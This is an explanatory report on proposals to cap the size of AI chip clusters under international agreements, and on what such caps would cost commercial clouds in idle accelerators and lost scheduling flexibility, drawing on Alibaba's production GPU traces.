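# What capping the size of AI clusters would cost commercial clouds in idle chips, scheduling losses and economies of scale

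## How clouds share AI chips, and the proposals to cap cluster size

Cloud companies run artificial intelligence (AI) on large stocks of specialised chips that many customers share. A cluster cap limits how many of these chips, or how much computing power, one connected group of them may contain. Researchers have proposed such caps for international agreements that would slow or halt the development of more powerful AI. They reason that a cap should hinder training far more than inference. A model learns during training by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, and the finished model answers requests during inference. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, all exchanging data constantly, while one copy of the finished model runs on anything from a handful of chips to a full rack.

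Commercial clouds save money by serving many users and jobs from one shared stock of chips, a practice known as pooling, and by moving chips between training and inference as demand changes. If a cap stopped some of that, a cloud would need more chips to do the same work. The extra capacity that the cap requires is the number of additional chips as a percentage of the uncapped fleet. Additional chips would be hard to find at present. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says American AI companies cannot get enough.

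### From one chip to a fleet

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators differ widely in speed, so policy documents often count them in H100-equivalents, where the unit is one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Accelerators sit in servers, also called nodes. A node with Nvidia chips usually holds eight. Google's TPU machines hold four, and sixteen machines make up a rack, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

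Inside a node, accelerators exchange data over short dedicated links that are much faster than the network between nodes. For servers with Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the internal links at about 600 gigabytes per second. A fast network connection between nodes carries perhaps 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes. (A byte is eight bits. Proposals for caps use both units, and confusing them changes a limit eightfold.)

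Manufacturers have since extended the fast links across whole racks. Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs this way, compared with eight in the older server. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls such a group a "pod", as Nvidia does, but he warns that Meta uses the word for a much larger island within a cluster's network. In the proposals for caps, a pod is whatever group of chips the rule allows to communicate at full speed.

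A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Clusters range from a few nodes at a university to the more than 100,000 H100s that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives as typical for training a leading model. Clouds group neighbouring data centers into regions, and a company's fleet is everything it runs across all its regions. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, puts Google's fleet at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025.

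### What the scheduler does

The scheduler is the program that decides which job gets which accelerators, and when. A customer submits a job and states how many accelerators it needs, of what type, and often how close together they must be. The job joins a queue, and the scheduler looks for free accelerators that fit the request, a step known as placement. Placement is harder than counting free chips because a training job for 64 accelerators normally needs all 64 at the same moment and on the same fast network. It cannot start with 60, or with 64 scattered over two buildings.

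The scheduler runs jobs in order of priority, so a bank that pays for guaranteed service comes ahead of a research team paying a lower rate. If no chips are free for an urgent job, the scheduler can stop a less urgent one and take its chips, which is called preemption. Training jobs can resume after being stopped because they regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of their progress. They lose the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart.

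User requests are handled differently, by a router that spreads them among the running copies of a model. A text request is tiny, and any cluster that holds a copy of the model can answer it. A training job too big for its cluster is harder to accommodate.

### One accelerator's day

This example of an accelerator's day is invented, but each step is ordinary practice. At nine in the morning, the accelerator, one of eight in a node, holds one eighth of a chat model's weights and helps answer questions from office workers. Traffic peaks in the afternoon. The cloud runs a few more copies of the model than the average load requires so that it can handle sudden surges, which means the accelerator usually has some idle time.

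By ten in the evening, most users have gone. The cloud shuts down this copy of the model, and the scheduler gives the node to a batch inference job, summarizing a million archived articles that a publisher needs by the next day. Clouds sell batch inference as a separate product. DigitalOcean's *Inference Limits* sets a 24-hour completion window for batch jobs and counts them against different limits from live requests.

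The summaries are done by one in the morning. A low-priority training job has been waiting for 32 accelerators, and the scheduler now starts it on this node and three others. When users return at seven, the scheduler preempts the training job and the node reloads the chat model. The training resumes from its checkpoint on the next four nodes to come free, possibly in a different hall.

A cloud needs fewer accelerators if it serves users and runs batch work and training on the same ones. Suppose that serving users takes 1,000 accelerators for twelve hours of the day and 400 for the twelve hours at night. Batch work and training take another 7,200 accelerator-hours a day and can run at any time. With separate fleets, the company would need 1,000 accelerators for its users and 300 running around the clock for everything else. With a shared fleet, it would need only 1,000, because the 600 that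 users don't need at night would supply the 7,200 hours. Separation would therefore require 30 percent more accelerators. This example overstates the benefit of sharing, because no real fleet fills its idle hours so completely, and production records show that many chips sit idle even in shared clusters.

### Proposals to limit connected chips

Gabriel Kulp and co-authors at RAND, an American policy research institute, introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. The manufacturer would assemble a set number of chips into a pod and authorise each chip in advance to use fast links only with the others in that pod. Communication with anything outside the pod would be slow, making it hard to combine pods for a large training run. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips would also check for altered firmware or extra connected chips, and stop working if they found either.

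O'Gara and colleagues do not specify how large such a pod should be and list its size as an open research question. Another open question is how to replace failed chips. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a pod that accepts only its original members shrinks with each failure unless it has a secure way to admit replacements.

They also describe a looser alternative, the adjustable cap. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It could communicate with no more than a set number of others, and only a trusted authority such as a regulator could raise that number. A variant limits the total bandwidth among chips instead. This proposal doesn't specify a size either. Clouds would find it easier to work with than a fixed set, because the authority could permit a larger cluster for an approved job and reduce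 it again afterwards.

The most detailed numbers come from a third approach, which restricts the network equipment between pods instead of the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) work out how slow the links between pods must be, using an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with each copy spread over 128 H100s. They set the pod size at 128 chips because that is enough for efficient inference. Links inside the pod would run at 400 gigabits per second or more.

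In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model each process their own batch of text. After every batch, the copies must share their gradients, the corrections to be made to each weight. For this model, that means sharing 405 billion 16-bit numbers, or about 810 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, a measured rate of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per second on 16 chips scales up to 40,000 per second for the pod, which requires 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

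Because a determined developer could reduce the bandwidth that training needs, Scher and Thiergart suppose that gradients are sent 100 times less often and compressed to a hundredth of their size, which lowers the need to 13.1 megabytes per second. They propose a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second. That is enough for the tokens but only about a hundredth of what the gradients need. They aim to make large training runs about 100 times slower, so that a three-month run would take 25 years. They offer the figures as an illustration and say that AI developers would need to be involved in setting real limits. At 128 H100-equivalents per pod, a fleet the size of Google's would be divided into about 23,000 pods.

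The limit also slows the loading of models. At 1 megabit per second, loading the weights of Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that opens the fast connection from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. That may suit a pod that runs the same model all week, but the accelerator in the hypothetical day changed work three times between one evening and the next morning, and each change requires loading something new.

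Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the underlying assumption on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. All of their inference stayed below the hard limit they suggest, 1 megabyte per second, but the image traffic would have exceeded Scher and Thiergart's limit, which is one-eighth as high. A test with four GPUs and small models is enough to confirm that the gap between training and inference exists, but it is weak evidence for how much traffic a busy commercial pod would produce.

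Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes a looser limit in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod is one rack of 72 GPUs with an outside connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the bandwidth Scher and Thiergart allow. A router sends every request to a random pod, so pods cannot easily pass intermediate results to one another. Lucid Computing, which had not yet built the system, estimated that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would need at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long.

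This design would disrupt the accelerator's overnight schedule in a different way. Pods may only run inference, so the archived articles could still be processed after ten in the evening, but the training job at one in the morning would have to run elsewhere. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, a job for 32 accelerators could go ahead because it fits well within a pod of 128.

Critics, including Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, think advances in distributed training will make all these kinds of cap less effective. Distributed training lets loosely connected groups of chips train one model together.

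The cost to clouds has received much less attention. Scher and Thiergart expect well-chosen limits to cost little for text inference and smaller training runs. The drawbacks they list include inspectors, physical security, new networking equipment and possibly the loss of image and video generation, but not chips that stand idle because work cannot reach them. The number of idle chips would depend on whether a cap cuts only the fast links between clusters, also stops jobs and requests from moving between them, or also requires each cluster to have its own building and staff.

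### Registration and consolidation

A cap forbids clusters above a certain size, whereas a registration threshold permits them but requires the owner to declare them. The two are easy to confuse because both are set as a number of chips. The best-known small number in this debate, 16 H100-equivalents, is a registration threshold. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI.

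Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the rule, but adding a third server brings the group under it. The rule also covers a single GB200 rack. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second test, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, however slow its chips.

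The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because that many chips, running at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one, so an unregistered cluster could do little harm in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find, though the draft allows the threshold to be lowered to 8.

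Within 120 days, clusters above the threshold would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection. The treaty would bar governments from spreading their chips over so many sites that monitoring became impractical, and owners from splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold. Large data centers would stay in place and remain privately owned. Smaller holdings might have to move into them, with the owners working remotely. According to the notes to a parallel treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this would be no great burden because cloud customers already work remotely. A cloud would lose the customers whose training runs the treaty bans, but it could still pool its chips for the rest, and the treaty would concentrate more chips in large sites.

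Both kinds of rule could still apply to the same building. Scher and Thiergart designed their link limits for data centers with inspectors and cameras, to show that the chips inside are not training a large model. A cloud in that position would run one big site with thousands of small pods. The pods could share staff, a power supply and spare parts, and a single scheduler could send work to all of them.

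## Deciding what the cap would separate

A network cap limits only the fast links between clusters. A building can hold thousands of small clusters under a single scheduler, which can still send a request or a job to any cluster with room for it. Operational separation also confines jobs, requests and spare capacity to each cluster. Every cluster has its own customers, queue and reserve, and a full cluster cannot pass work to an idle one. Full separation also gives each cluster its own building, power supply, storage and staff.

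Suppose one cluster of 128 accelerators has waiting jobs that need 40 more accelerators, while 40 are idle in a neighboring cluster. Under a network cap, the scheduler starts those jobs in the neighboring cluster, but operational separation would force the cloud to either buy 40 accelerators or make its customers wait.

Rules will rarely use these names, and a definition can impose a stricter form than its drafters intended. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts all chips in the same place as one cluster, however slow the links between them. That wording does little harm in a registration rule, but in a cap it would forbid two full-sized clusters in one building, so each would need its own site.

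### What may cross

| | Network cap | Operational separation | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | To any cluster | To the customer's own cluster | To the customer's own cluster |
| Whole jobs | To any cluster large enough | No | No |
| Model weights | Yes, as fast as the link allows | Only to install or update a model | Separate delivery to each site |
| Checkpoints | Yes, as fast as the link allows | No | No |
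| Stored data | One shared store | One store, divided by cluster | Own store |
| Spare parts | Shared | Shared | Own stock |
| Staff | Shared | Shared | Own staff |
| Power and cooling | Shared | Shared | Own supply |

Real rules may combine provisions from different columns, especially for spare parts, because a spare chip can also enlarge a cluster. Under the draft treaty, owners must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip and then wait for approval. A broken chip still counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. If a cap included both provisions, a failed chip would still count toward the limit, and a replacement from another site would take at least two weeks to arrive.

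Security rules can go further than any of the three forms. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that the constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

### Why requests fit through a slow link

The speed of the link determines how much a cloud can use the freedom that the network cap leaves it. The table below gives transfer times at the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest, at a thousand times that speed, and at the speed of one fast data-center connection. The assumed sizes are 17 bits per token and two bytes per weight. A checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, because it also stores the training method's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights.

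| What crosses | Size | 1 megabit per second | 1 gigabit per second | 400 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request of 1,000 tokens | 2 KB | 0.02 seconds | Instant | Instant |
| Weights, 8-billion-weight model | 16 GB | 36 hours | 2 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Training text, 10 billion tokens | 21 GB | 2 days | 3 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| Checkpoint, 8-billion-weight model | 96 GB | 9 days | 13 minutes | 2 seconds |
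| Weights, Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 75 days | 1.8 hours | 16 seconds |
| Gradients, Llama 3.1 405B, one exchange | 810 GB | 75 days | 1.8 hours | 16 seconds |
| Checkpoint, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9 TB | 450 days | 11 hours | 1.6 minutes |

The last three rows concern the same model, whose gradients are exactly as large as its weights. A cloud loads the weights once and may then serve users for weeks, but ordinary training sends the gradients every 6.2 seconds. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take 1.8 hours, making training about a thousand times slower.

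Scher and Thiergart allow for a total 10,000-fold reduction in this traffic, based on two kinds of experiment. In one, groups of chips trained separately for many steps before comparing results. This worked with 500 steps between exchanges for a model with 150 million weights, and with 125 steps, at a slight loss of quality, for one with 1.1 billion. In the other, researchers compressed gradients 117-fold while fine-tuning a finished model. Nobody had combined the two at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and Scher and Thiergart call their figure rough. If it is right, a link of 1 gigabit per second could carry nearly ten times the reduced traffic, so a limit as loose as Lucid Computing's depends on its random routing as well as on bandwidth.

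A tight limit on traffic between clusters affects the estimate because it also makes training jobs hard to move. At 1 megabit per second, the rule may allow a preempted training job to resume in another cluster, but even a small model's checkpoint would take nine days to get there. The job would have to wait, perhaps two days, for the fast connection to open again. The limit therefore comes close to operational separation for training jobs, though it is still a network cap for text requests.

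A cloud also cannot serve a large model by spreading it over several clusters, because too much data would have to pass between them. Between one layer of Llama 3.1 405B and the next, each token is represented by a list of 16,384 numbers, which takes up about 15,000 times as many bits as the token itself. At 40,000 tokens per second, the clusters would have to transfer 1.3 gigabytes per second. Each copy of a model must therefore fit inside one cluster. A cluster consisting of one server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is too little to hold this model at 16 bits per weight, but one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s has 1,440 gigabytes, which is enough.

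### Chips or computing power

A cap in H100-equivalents allows fewer chips with each faster generation. Scher and colleagues put one H100 at 989 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them reach 15,824. Nvidia lists 36,000 teraflops for a board of eight B200s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the listed speed by skipping zeros. Without it, the board reaches 18,000 teraflops, or 2,250 per chip. Seven B200s, at 15,750 teraflops, therefore just fit under a cap of 16 H100-equivalents, while a full board of eight exceeds it at about 18.

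Seven B200s do as much arithmetic as 16 H100s, so the smaller number is not itself a loss. But Nvidia sells these boards only with eight chips. Under a hard cap at this level, a cloud that kept its eight-chip servers would have to switch off one chip in each and buy 14 percent more chips to do the same work.

Memory can become the tighter limit. Seven B200s have 1,260 gigabytes of memory, just under the draft treaty's limit of 1,280. The B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200 but much more memory, about 2.1 terabytes on a board of eight, so only four would fit within the limit.

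For the newest chips, the number that fit under the cap depends on whether the rule counts 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU, now in full production, at 4,000 teraflops at 16 bits. At that rating, three would fit, and a fourth would exceed the cap by about 1 percent. The draft treaty also defines the H100-equivalent by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 and B200 score the same at 8 bits as at 16, because halving the bits doubles their speed. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its 8-bit score equals that of almost nine H100s, and only one would fit.

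The same arithmetic applies to whole racks. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 GPUs and holds about 182 H100-equivalents. Its successor, the Rubin rack, also has 72 GPUs but holds 291 H100-equivalents measured by 16-bit speed, or 637 measured by total processing performance. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes a system of up to 144 Amazon Trainium3 chips, or about 183 H100-equivalents. A cap of 128 chips would therefore allow the GB300 rack and forbid the full Amazon system, although the two have about the same computing power. A cap of 200 H100-equivalents would allow both but forbid the Rubin rack.

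### Caps and the products on sale

The next table compares four possible caps with current hardware. The last two columns use 16-bit speed.

| Cap | Largest fit, if the cap counts chips | B200s, if it counts H100-equivalents | Rubin GPUs, if it counts H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One eight-GPU server | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | One Trainium2 UltraServer | 28 | 15 |
| 256 | Three 72-GPU racks | 112 | 63 |
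| 4,096 | 56 racks of 72 GPUs | 1,800 | 1,012 |

The system in the second row has 64 chips (Amazon, *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available*, 2024), exactly the number its cap allows. Nvidia's racks have eight too many.

Google builds much larger groups. Nvidia's fast-link groups stop at 576 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives a fast-link group of 1,152 for the TPU 8i, Google's current inference chip. A cap of 4,096 would leave room for three such groups, while a cap of 256 would be too small for one. The TPU 8t, the training counterpart, comes in pods of 9,600, according to Google Cloud. Each pod is equivalent to roughly 30,000 H100s, and even the loosest cap in the table would split it into three.

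A fast-link group is usually only part of a cluster. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that each TPU 8t chip has 19.2 terabits per second of bandwidth inside its pod and 400 gigabits per second outside it. The outside connection is 48 times slower, but Google uses these connections to join more than 134,000 chips in one network. A rule that limited only the fastest links would leave that network intact. The draft treaty's 25-gigabit test would cover it, because each chip's outside connection is 16 times that speed.

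### Inspection and reversal

A network cap is quick to reverse, which Scher and Thiergart see as both a strength and a weakness. Operators could restore large clusters by changing the network equipment if large training runs became safe, but a government that abandoned the agreement could do the same. Inspectors would also have to tell permitted traffic from forbidden traffic and look for hidden connections. A connection of about 500 megabits per second, the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters, so a cheater would not have to tamper with every chip.

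Operational separation makes the inspector's job simpler because clusters have no reason to exchange work, so any data link between them is suspicious, however slow. Operational separation is only a little harder to undo, unless the operator has also removed the cables. Full separation takes much longer to reverse, because the owner must connect distant buildings or move the chips into one hall with enough power and cooling. Operational separation prevents the cloud from using idle chips in other clusters, and full separation also prevents clusters from sharing spare parts, technicians and backup power.

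Separate buildings also give inspectors more places to visit. Scher and colleagues want fewer sites, each perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. Google's fleet alone would fill about 730 buildings at 4,096 H100-equivalents each, or about 23,000 at 128 each. Regulators would find it far easier to divide clusters inside large, inspected buildings. Full separation into very small clusters is therefore the least likely form of cap, though it gives a useful upper bound on cost.

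### A checklist for the estimate

Two people who fill in this list differently are estimating the cost of different policies.

1. How large may a cluster be? The answer should say whether broken chips and spares on the shelf count.
2. What is the unit? If it is computing power, the estimate needs the number format, any limit on memory and the generation of chips that the cloud will own when the rule takes effect.
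3. What may cross between clusters? Every row of the first table needs an answer, along with the link speed in each direction and the timing of any fast connection.
4. Must existing sites be rebuilt? A rule might require new network equipment, smaller racks or new buildings, and it might apply only to future sites. The answer should include the deadline.
5. Which workloads are exempt? The draft treaty allows exemptions from its training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If a cap let such work use large clusters, the estimate should leave those chips out of the capped fleet. It should also ask whether they may take ordinary jobs when they are idle, because otherwise the exemption creates one more separate fleet.

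## Measuring idle capacity and job sizes before any cap

Extra capacity is how many more accelerators a capped fleet needs to do the same work as an uncapped fleet, which also has some idle accelerators. Suppose an uncapped fleet of 1,000 accelerators keeps 930 assigned to jobs, and under a cap the scheduler can keep only 88 percent assigned. The same jobs then need 930 ÷ 0.88, or about 1,057 accelerators, which is 5.7 percent more than the uncapped fleet. Comparing the capped fleet with an ideal one in which no chip is ever idle would give 13.6 percent, which would wrongly attribute to the cap the idle capacity that existed without it.

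The two fleets must also offer the same service, so an estimate should compare them when both are busy and their customers wait equally long. Chips may be idle because the scheduler is poor or because there are too few customers, as Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Kant*, which describes a scheduler built by the Chinese company ZTE. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the share of assigned chips together with waiting times. A cap on a cloud that is one-third empty for lack of customers could appear to do no harm until demand grew.

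### Four measures of how busy a chip is

The allocation ratio is the number of accelerators assigned to jobs divided by the number available. Over a longer period, it is the GPU-hours assigned divided by the GPU-hours available, where one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour. Zeng and colleagues count time from when the scheduler reserves the chip, even if the job's software is still downloading.

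Three other measures describe what the assigned chips are doing. Time-based GPU utilization is the share of time a chip spends computing anything at all. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), 132 of them in an H100, and SM utilization is the average share of these at work. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model strictly requires divided by the most the chip could do in the same time.

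In a hypothetical example, a training job holds eight of the ten H100s in a small cluster. Each minute, the eight chips compute for 36 seconds and wait 24 seconds for data. While they compute, half of their streaming multiprocessors (SMs) are active. The model has 8 billion weights, and each chip processes 2,000 tokens per second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so each chip does the necessary arithmetic at 96 teraflops, against a peak of 989.

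| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation ratio | 8 of 10 chips | 80% |
| GPU utilization | 36 of 60 seconds | 60% |
| SM utilization | Half the SMs for 60% of the time | 30% |
| MFU | 96 of 989 teraflops | 10% |

The last three results are averages over the eight assigned chips. Averaged over all ten, MFU would be 8 percent. GPU utilization is the easiest of the four measures to misread. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the intensity of use, but the Nvidia counter they name records only whether the chip was running something, so a chip that used one of its 132 SMs all day would score 100 percent.

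The allocation ratio matters most for a cap, because an assigned chip is unavailable to anyone else even when it does little work. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) also matters if smaller clusters slow jobs down. If a cap lowered the allocation ratio from 93 to 88 percent and MFU from 40 to 38 percent, the two losses would multiply, and a cloud would need about 11 percent more capacity to do the same work.

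The gap between assigned and active chips can be large. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting two hours or more, the assigned GPUs were active for 61 percent of the time. For another 15 percent, a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing for at least five seconds at a time, often after a data transfer. For the remaining 24 percent, no program was loaded, for example because the job was still downloading a model. The allocation ratio counts all of this time as used. The percentages may not apply to commercial clouds, which run fewer experiments than universities do. A job that waits for its data will usually wait just as long in a small cluster, so this waste should be counted both with and without a cap.

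### Alibaba's production fleet

The largest public record of a shared AI fleet comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of 2025, during which 81 Alibaba departments submitted 14 million jobs to a fleet of GPUs from Nvidia and other makers. The fleet had 155,410 GPUs at the end of the period, up from 111,321 at the start, according to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026).

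The fleet was already divided into 17 clusters, according to Meiyi Li's *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), a separate study of the same data for electricity grid planners. More than 99 percent of jobs also require a particular GPU model, of which there are about a dozen. The average allocation ratio is 93 percent (68 percent without the low-priority jobs that fill otherwise idle chips), but it ranges from 81 percent for Nvidia's A100 to 99 percent for its A30. The baseline should treat each model as a separate stock, because a comparison with 155,410 interchangeable GPUs would count divisions that customers had already made as effects of the cap.

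Online inference, which serves users while they wait, accounts for 54.6 percent of the workload, offline (batch) inference for 21.6 percent, training for 19.5 percent and interactive development for 3.4 percent. Li and colleagues do not give the unit for these shares. It is probably GPU time rather than a count of records, because offline inference makes up 80 percent of the execution records that Zhang and Liao counted. About 70 percent of the GPU-hours for online inference go to older kinds of model than those behind chatbots, such as models that recommend products or read text in images.

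Departments request substantially more GPUs for online inference and training by day than late at night. SM utilization follows user traffic in online inference but stays level around the clock in training. Offline inference drops sharply at weekends. Electricity use would be a poor measure of this cycle. Meiyi Li estimates that the fleet's power draw varies by only about 6 percent within a day, partly because assigned GPUs draw considerable power even when lightly used.

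The median SM utilization of online inference is 6 percent. Utilization at Alibaba was already low in 2020, when the median task used about 4 percent of one GPU (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). But the other 94 percent is hard to use for other work. Generative models, which produce text or images, use 5 percent of the SMs but fill 94 percent of the memory, leaving no room for a second sizable model. The older models use 20 percent of the memory and could share a chip more easily, but departments rarely do this because jobs on the same GPU slow each other down. None of this depends on the number of chips in the cluster.

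Li and colleagues left out of the trace the pre-training of the largest models, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. This training typically runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. The trace therefore suits a cloud that serves many departments or customers, but it understates the size of the largest jobs at a company that also builds leading models.

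### Testing a much lower estimate of use

In October 2026, Zhang and Liao published a lower estimate of the same fleet's use. They added up the GPU-hours requested in the trace's execution records and got 255.0 million, or 43.4 percent of the 587.7 million that the servers could have supplied. That share is hard to reconcile with an allocation ratio of 93 percent.

Missing records are the most likely explanation. Meiyi Li had already found that the execution records match only 58.8 percent of the GPU-hours in the whole trace and become nearly complete only from about day 110. In the last 75 days, jobs held 251.9 million GPU-hours, almost as many as Zhang and Liao count for all 185 days. Even if all 155,410 GPUs had been in place throughout, they could have supplied only 279.7 million. Jobs therefore held at least 90 percent of the supply, which fits the 93 percent that Alibaba's own researchers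 report. An estimate should not treat the other 57 percent as spare chips.

Zhang and Liao also found that 52.7 percent of 40.1 million execution records never became ready, meaning the system never marked the software as properly started. All but one of the requests fit on the server the scheduler chose, so lack of room was not the reason.

This percentage counts records, not GPU time. Half of the records lasted less than about 25 minutes. Roughly 87 percent of the records that never became ready were offline inference, while 92 percent of training records became ready. The readiness flag may also be unreliable for batch work. Kubernetes, the software Alibaba's scheduler is built on, uses it mainly to decide whether a program can receive user requests, and batch jobs receive none.

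The problem may still be real. The published averages imply that the longest tenth of the records account for at least 60 percent of all running time, and 36 percent of these long records never became ready. If that 36 percent did no work, the waste would be large.

In a simulation by Zhang and Liao, such jobs held 43.64 percent of GPUs. They fed a sample of the records into two synthetic clusters and a snapshot of the real one, with requests totaling 1 to 2.5 times the available GPUs. The result is close to the 43.4 percent above only by coincidence.

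Whatever the true share, a job that fails to start would hold as many chips in a small cluster as in a large one. The waste would increase the number of chips in both fleets by about the same proportion, so the percentage of extra capacity would stay nearly the same.

### Job sizes by number and by time

A cap affects jobs according to their size, so estimates of its effect depend on whether one counts jobs or the GPU-hours they use. In Alibaba's trace, the median job requests 2 GPUs and the mean is 11, so the smaller half of the jobs accounts for no more than about 9 percent of the GPUs requested. The largest generative job used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. This one job, out of 14 million, took about 0.14 percent of all the GPU-hours the fleet could supply, nearly 20,000 times an equal share.

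Execution records are misleading about job size because each one covers only the part of a job that runs on one server. A job on 2,000 GPUs could therefore appear as 250 separate records of eight GPUs each. Of the records that Zhang and Liao examined, 78 percent are for exactly one GPU and only 0.7 percent are for more than eight, but the field that should link records from the same job is empty in 89 percent of them.

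Counting jobs can also make a cluster built to train large models look like one used for small experiments. Acme is a data center for developing language models, and its 2023 records are public as *AcmeTrace*. They cover 470,497 GPU jobs on two clusters over six months. Li and colleagues put the median request at 1 GPU and the mean at 5. About 93 percent of the jobs were short tests of models, which used few resources.

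Zeng and colleagues also cite figures by GPU time for clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs. More than 90 percent of jobs use fewer than 8 GPUs, but they take less than 10 percent of GPU time. Jobs on 256 GPUs or more take over half. The next table shows 1,000 invented jobs that fit these proportions. Its last two columns give the shares of jobs and of accelerator-hours that would exceed a cap set at that row's size.

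| Accelerators per job | Jobs | Hours each | Accelerator-hours | Jobs above the cap | Accelerator-hours above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 40% | 97% |
| 4 | 310 | 5 | 6,200 | 9% | 91% |
| 8 | 50 | 25 | 10,000 | 4% | 81% |
| 64 | 30 | 12.5 | 24,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 256 | 8 | 12.5 | 25,600 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 15 | 30,720 | 0% | 0% |

A cap of 4,096 would allow all of these jobs. A cap of 64 would allow 99 percent of them, but the 1 percent it blocked would account for more than half of the work.

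### The share of work above a cap

In a real trace, this share is the accelerator-hours of all jobs larger than the cap divided by the accelerator-hours of all jobs. If the cap is in H100-equivalents, each job's size needs to be converted to that unit first.

The relevant size of a job is the number of accelerators that must work together, which may be much smaller than the number it requests. For example, an online service might request 200 accelerators to run 50 copies of a model on four accelerators each. A network cap of 128 would allow this service unchanged, because each copy fits in one cluster. Operational separation would force the owner to split it into at least two services, each with its own users. A training job that needs all 200 accelerators at once would exceed the cap in either case.

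Most of Alibaba's online inference would probably fit even under a cap of eight chips. Over one month, models with fewer than 100 billion weights used 96 percent of the GPU-hours spent serving Qwen, the company's own family of language models. Such a model needs less than 200 gigabytes of memory, which fits easily in a server with eight H100s. A newer method may be an exception, because it reads the prompt on one group of GPUs, writes the answer on another, and must pass a lot of data between them. By the end of the trace, this method was using about 3,800 GPUs a day, or 2.5 percent of the fleet, although some of these groups may be small enough to fit under the cap.

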